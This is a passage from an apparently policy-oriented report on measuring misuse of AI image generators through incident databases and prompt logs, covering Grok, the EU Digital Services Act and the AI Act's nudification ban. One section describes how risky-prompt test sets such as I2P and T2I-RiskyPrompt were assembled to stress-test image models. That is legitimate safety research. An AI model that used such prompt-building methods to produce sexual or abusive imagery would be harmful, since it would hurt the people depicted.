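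Some kinds of misuse are much more likely to be reported than others. Marchal and colleagues warn that the media favor sensational cases and may miss covert ones. Li and colleagues expect databases to contain too many deepfake impersonations, which the public understands easily, and too few cases of people secretly using AI at work or school. Gradual harm is also unlikely to appear, because the databases define an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 1,331 incidents involving children, which tend to come to light when the harm is highly visible, socially alarming or easy for institutions to recognize.

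Log studies are more likely to detect misuse that is recognizable from a prompt's wording. Fake personas were the most common tactic involving images in the media reports, but a request for a fake persona's profile picture looks like any other request for a portrait. A sexual request is much easier to find if it contains sexual words. This may partly explain why sexual content is so prominent in research on logs, while deception and fraud are prominent in research on incidents.

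Dividing the incidents in a database by the requests in a log would not give the chance that a request causes harm, because the database and the log cover different tools and people. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out that no regulator counts deepfake incidents per unit of use. Its analysis covers 296 incidents and 1,114 media reports about them. The raw numbers surged in 2023, but after a correction for media attention and the availability of tools, the main change came in March 2022.

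Organizations that deal with victims or illegal material have other evidence of harm. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) brings together police complaints, surveys of victims and figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. The foundation assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. These figures are evidence that people made such videos and that the videos reached places where the charity could find them. But the figures count only what its analysts assessed, so part of the increase could come from more searching or more reports from the public.

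## What safety teams and regulators can use prompt logs for

A safety team might use a prompt log to decide which requests to block, and a regulator might use one to decide whether the company has done enough. How good the evidence has to be depends on the claim behind the decision:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| People use the model for something nobody foresaw | A few genuine requests, with their context | Treating a striking case as a common one |
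| One kind of misuse is more common than another | Prevalence of both in the same log and unit, after correction for labeling mistakes | Comparing numbers of flags, or figures from different logs |
| A safeguard worked | The same measure before and after, and a check on where users went | Counting only finished images on one site |
| Requests harmed a certain number of people | Who is in the pictures, whether they agreed, and what happened afterward | Counting images or requests as victims |

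### What each claim takes

Unforeseen uses are the easiest to establish from prompt logs. Someone has to read the requests and rule out misread wording and tests by the company's own staff, but three or four real cases are enough to justify a new category or a new safety test. A single illegal image can justify a report to the authorities, however rare such images are. AI Forensics reported some of the Grok material it found, including pictures of people who might be minors, to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organization with official status for flagging illegal content.

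A safety team can't reliably rank risks by flag rates alone, because classifiers differ in precision and recall. Suppose a team's classifiers flag 1 percent of prompts as requests for forged documents and 0.5 percent as sexual requests about real people. If the first classifier has 90 percent precision and 90 percent recall, the true share of forgery requests is also 1 percent. If the second has 80 percent precision but only 20 percent recall, the true share of sexual requests is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 2 percent, which reverses the order. The team also has to decide how many forged receipts are as bad as one sexual picture of a classmate, which it can't determine from logs.

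To judge a safeguard, a safety team needs to know where users went after it was introduced. Suppose a new filter cuts harmful requests on one site from 10,000 a week to 1,000, while harmful requests on a rival site rise from 2,000 to 8,000. The first company can truthfully report a 90 percent drop, but the total across both sites has fallen by only 25 percent, from 12,000 to 9,000.

After Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum with over 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, many subscribers moved to the site MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The paper maps 11 kinds of technology behind sexual deepfakes, from training data to payment processors, and recommends studying how action against one affects the others.

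AI Forensics first measured @Grok's images during a craze that might have faded anyway, so the later drop in revealing images is weak evidence of how well X's safeguards worked. The comparison would have been much stronger with figures from a quieter month, from Grok's separate website and app, and from a similar service with no new safeguards.

Prompt logs are weakest as evidence of how many victims there are. A thousand images may show a thousand people or only one, and few prompts reveal whether the people shown consented. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes around 3 million images as non-consensual. That figure matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which didn't measure consent. Surveys and victims' complaints are better sources, but they also have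 gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* notes that Germany lacks reliable data on gender-based violence online.

### Test sets from users and from policies

Safety teams also test models by running a fixed set of risky prompts and counting how often the model makes a harmful picture. Schramowski and colleagues assembled an early set, I2P, in 2022. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that I2P has about 4,700 prompts in seven categories, all from Lexica, the public gallery of AI-generated images. Because the prompts came from users, I2P is evidence of what risky requests people made and how they worded them, but not of how common those requests were, because its makers were looking for risky prompts.

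Zhang and colleagues instead drew up 14 categories of risk from the policies of seven image services and technology companies. The categories include bloody scenes, trademarked logos and political figures. They then collected 12,251 prompts. Many of those about sex, violence and disturbing content came from existing sets, including I2P. For copyright, the researchers found pictures on the web and had GPT-4o write matching prompts. For illegal activities, GPT-4o listed objects associated with each activity and combined them at random.

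GPT-4o then rewrote all the prompts to make them clearer and more alike in style. The researchers removed near-duplicates, tried the rest on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped those that didn't produce the intended risky content. This left 6,432 prompts, about half the original number.

Zhang and colleagues' prompts are a more demanding test than I2P. In their comparison, 74 percent of the images from their prompts were risky, compared with 32 percent for I2P. Their prompts also had a perplexity of 86, against 2,587 for I2P. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and strings of specifiers are probably much less predictable than full sentences. Zhang and colleagues treat unclear wording as a flaw, which is reasonable when the aim is to find out what a model can produce. But many real users write unclearly, so a filter's score on polished prompts may not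 show how well it works on real ones.

The scores for individual models overstate how often a single picture is risky, because the test makes two pictures per prompt and counts the prompt as successful if either one is risky. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average score, at 92 percent. If every prompt were equally likely to succeed, that would mean about 72 percent of its individual pictures were risky.

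The researchers had also used Stable Diffusion 3 to choose the prompts, which partly explains its high score. They conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier, and the result for HiDream, which was not used to choose the prompts, gives this some support. HiDream was the strongest of the eight models tested and scored 90 percent, while the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 79 percent.

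T2I-RiskyPrompt provides almost no evidence of real demand. The number of logo prompts depends on how many the researchers created and kept, and even the prompts that came from real users have been reworded. It can, however, cover a type of misuse before anyone has tried it. Both sets contain only text, so neither can test the kind of request that spread on X, where users caused harm by applying a few words to someone's photo. To learn how often a filter fails in practice, a company has to check a random sample of its own log, including uploaded pictures.

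### Risk assessments and access to data

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess each year how their services could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, and to reduce those risks. Outside auditors review the platforms' safeguards, as Scott and Jahangir explain in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

X has published three annual assessments. Vergnolle says that none of them covered Grok and argues that X should have included it, as either part of X or a closely related system. In one assessment, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics found that X acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok. A regular random sample of requests to @Grok would have given X a much firmer basis for either judgment.

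Under Article 40 of the DSA, national regulators can approve researchers and require very large platforms to give them data for studying these risks. These platforms must also let qualifying researchers use data that is already public.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to provide that public data and using misleading blue checkmarks. The Commission accepted corrective measures from X in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X is still trying to have the fine annulled in court, with support from the US government (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

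The DSA covers Grok on X, but AI Forensics said in January that it didn't cover Grok's separate website and app. The EU's AI Act may help fill that gap. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which AI Forensics describes as a commitment to identify risks including sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented. The code is voluntary, but AI Forensics argues that the EU's AI Office could open an investigation based on these commitments.

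On January 8, 2026, the Commission extended an order requiring X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order could preserve records that researchers can't collect from X, such as refused requests, deleted posts and the company's own measurements, though it doesn't make any of them public.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers video and audio too. The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

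According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the ban applies to a provider that intends its system to make such material. It also applies if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct "observed or reported misuse".

Prompt logs are relevant to each part of the second situation. A few verified requests are enough to show that misuse is foreseeable. AI Forensics makes this argument about Grok, because users got sexualized images with simple requests, without having to get around any safeguards. Testers can repeat requests under controlled conditions to find out whether the outcome is reproducible.

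Judging whether safeguards are adequate is harder. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, describes adequate measures as ones that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of making it. Showing a reduction requires comparable measurements with and without the safeguard. The regulation lists abuse detection among the possible safeguards and says that companies with control over their systems could track misuse if they comply with privacy law.

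The Grok estimates don't measure how many images would have broken this ban. For adults, the ban covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the regulation excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the images researchers counted showed people in bikinis or underwear. Estimating how many broke the ban would require relabeling a sample using the legal definition.

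### What regulators cited and what has happened since

The official case for the ban seems to have relied little on measurements of use. The regulation refers to the "widespread use" of these systems, but neither it nor the Commission's announcement gives a figure. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the ban, said that people saw a gap in the law (Euronews, 2026). EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own process for reviewing prohibited practices.

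Kitson (2026), in the press article *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that up to 95 percent of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography and that 99 percent of deepfake pornography targets women. These figures describe online material and don't show what share of image requests are sexual or how many women the pictures depict.

The ban may be justified even without usage figures. Lawmakers who consider every instance of a practice seriously harmful need evidence that it happens and that existing law doesn't deal with it, but they don't need to know exactly how often it happens. Frequency matters more when they decide how much to spend on enforcement or whether the ban has worked.

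The first report on the ban's effects, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. A count of visits or requests before and after December 2 would be more informative, since a site can stay online even after losing most of its users.

Standalone nudification apps may fall outside the EU's Digital Services Act, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains, but the Act can cover services that help people find them. The European Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop such apps from spreading, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is also collecting comments on draft guidelines for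 the ban until January 8, 2027.

The Commission began investigating Grok under the DSA in January 2026, and on December 3 Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome. The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation on January 12 and published an update in October (Ofcom, 2026). The update also covers X's first quarterly report to Ofcom on how the platform handles complaints about suspected hate and terror content. Regular reports on image requests, with fixed definitions, would make it much easier to judge X's safeguards for Grok.

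DSA cases can take years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The case opened in April 2024, and the preliminary findings came 32 months later. Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in September 2028.

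The Meta case also shows that regulators cite measurements when they have them. The Commission says that millions of scam advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU. The number of times people saw the advertisements is a closer measure of harm than the number of requests to make them would be.

### Openness and privacy

Companies could make misuse easier to study by publishing their logs, but a prompt can expose both the person who typed it and the people it describes. New York Times reporters identified a 62-year-old widow in Georgia from a search log AOL published in 2006, partly through her searches for services in her town and for people with her surname. Others had copied the log before AOL withdrew it. Prompts can reveal just as much, for example when someone describes their own body or asks for a picture of a dead relative.

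People named in prompts have less protection than the users who wrote them, because they may never have used the service or heard of the log. Replacing user names with codes does not protect a student whose full name appears in a classmate's sexual request. A removal form helps only if the student knows the request exists, and publishing the request could humiliate the student again.

Logs can also leak. In 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found that GenNomis, a South Korean image generator, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than 90,000 files, including prompts and explicit pictures, some of which appeared to show children. Keeping logs for safety work or under a regulator's order therefore creates a risk of exposure.

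Audited access is a better default for provider logs than public release. Approved researchers could work on a secure system that records what they open. They would write their definitions in advance, read a random sample to check the labels, and take away only totals, with noise added to small counts. An outside auditor would confirm that the sample included refused requests and private use. This would allow the human checks that were impossible in Google's study of Gemini, without publishing anyone's prompts.

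Audited access also has drawbacks. Some people would still read private requests, and whoever approves the researchers could turn away critics. Fewer people could find mistakes than with a public log. Giving at least two independent teams access to the same sample would help, especially if the company had no say in choosing them.
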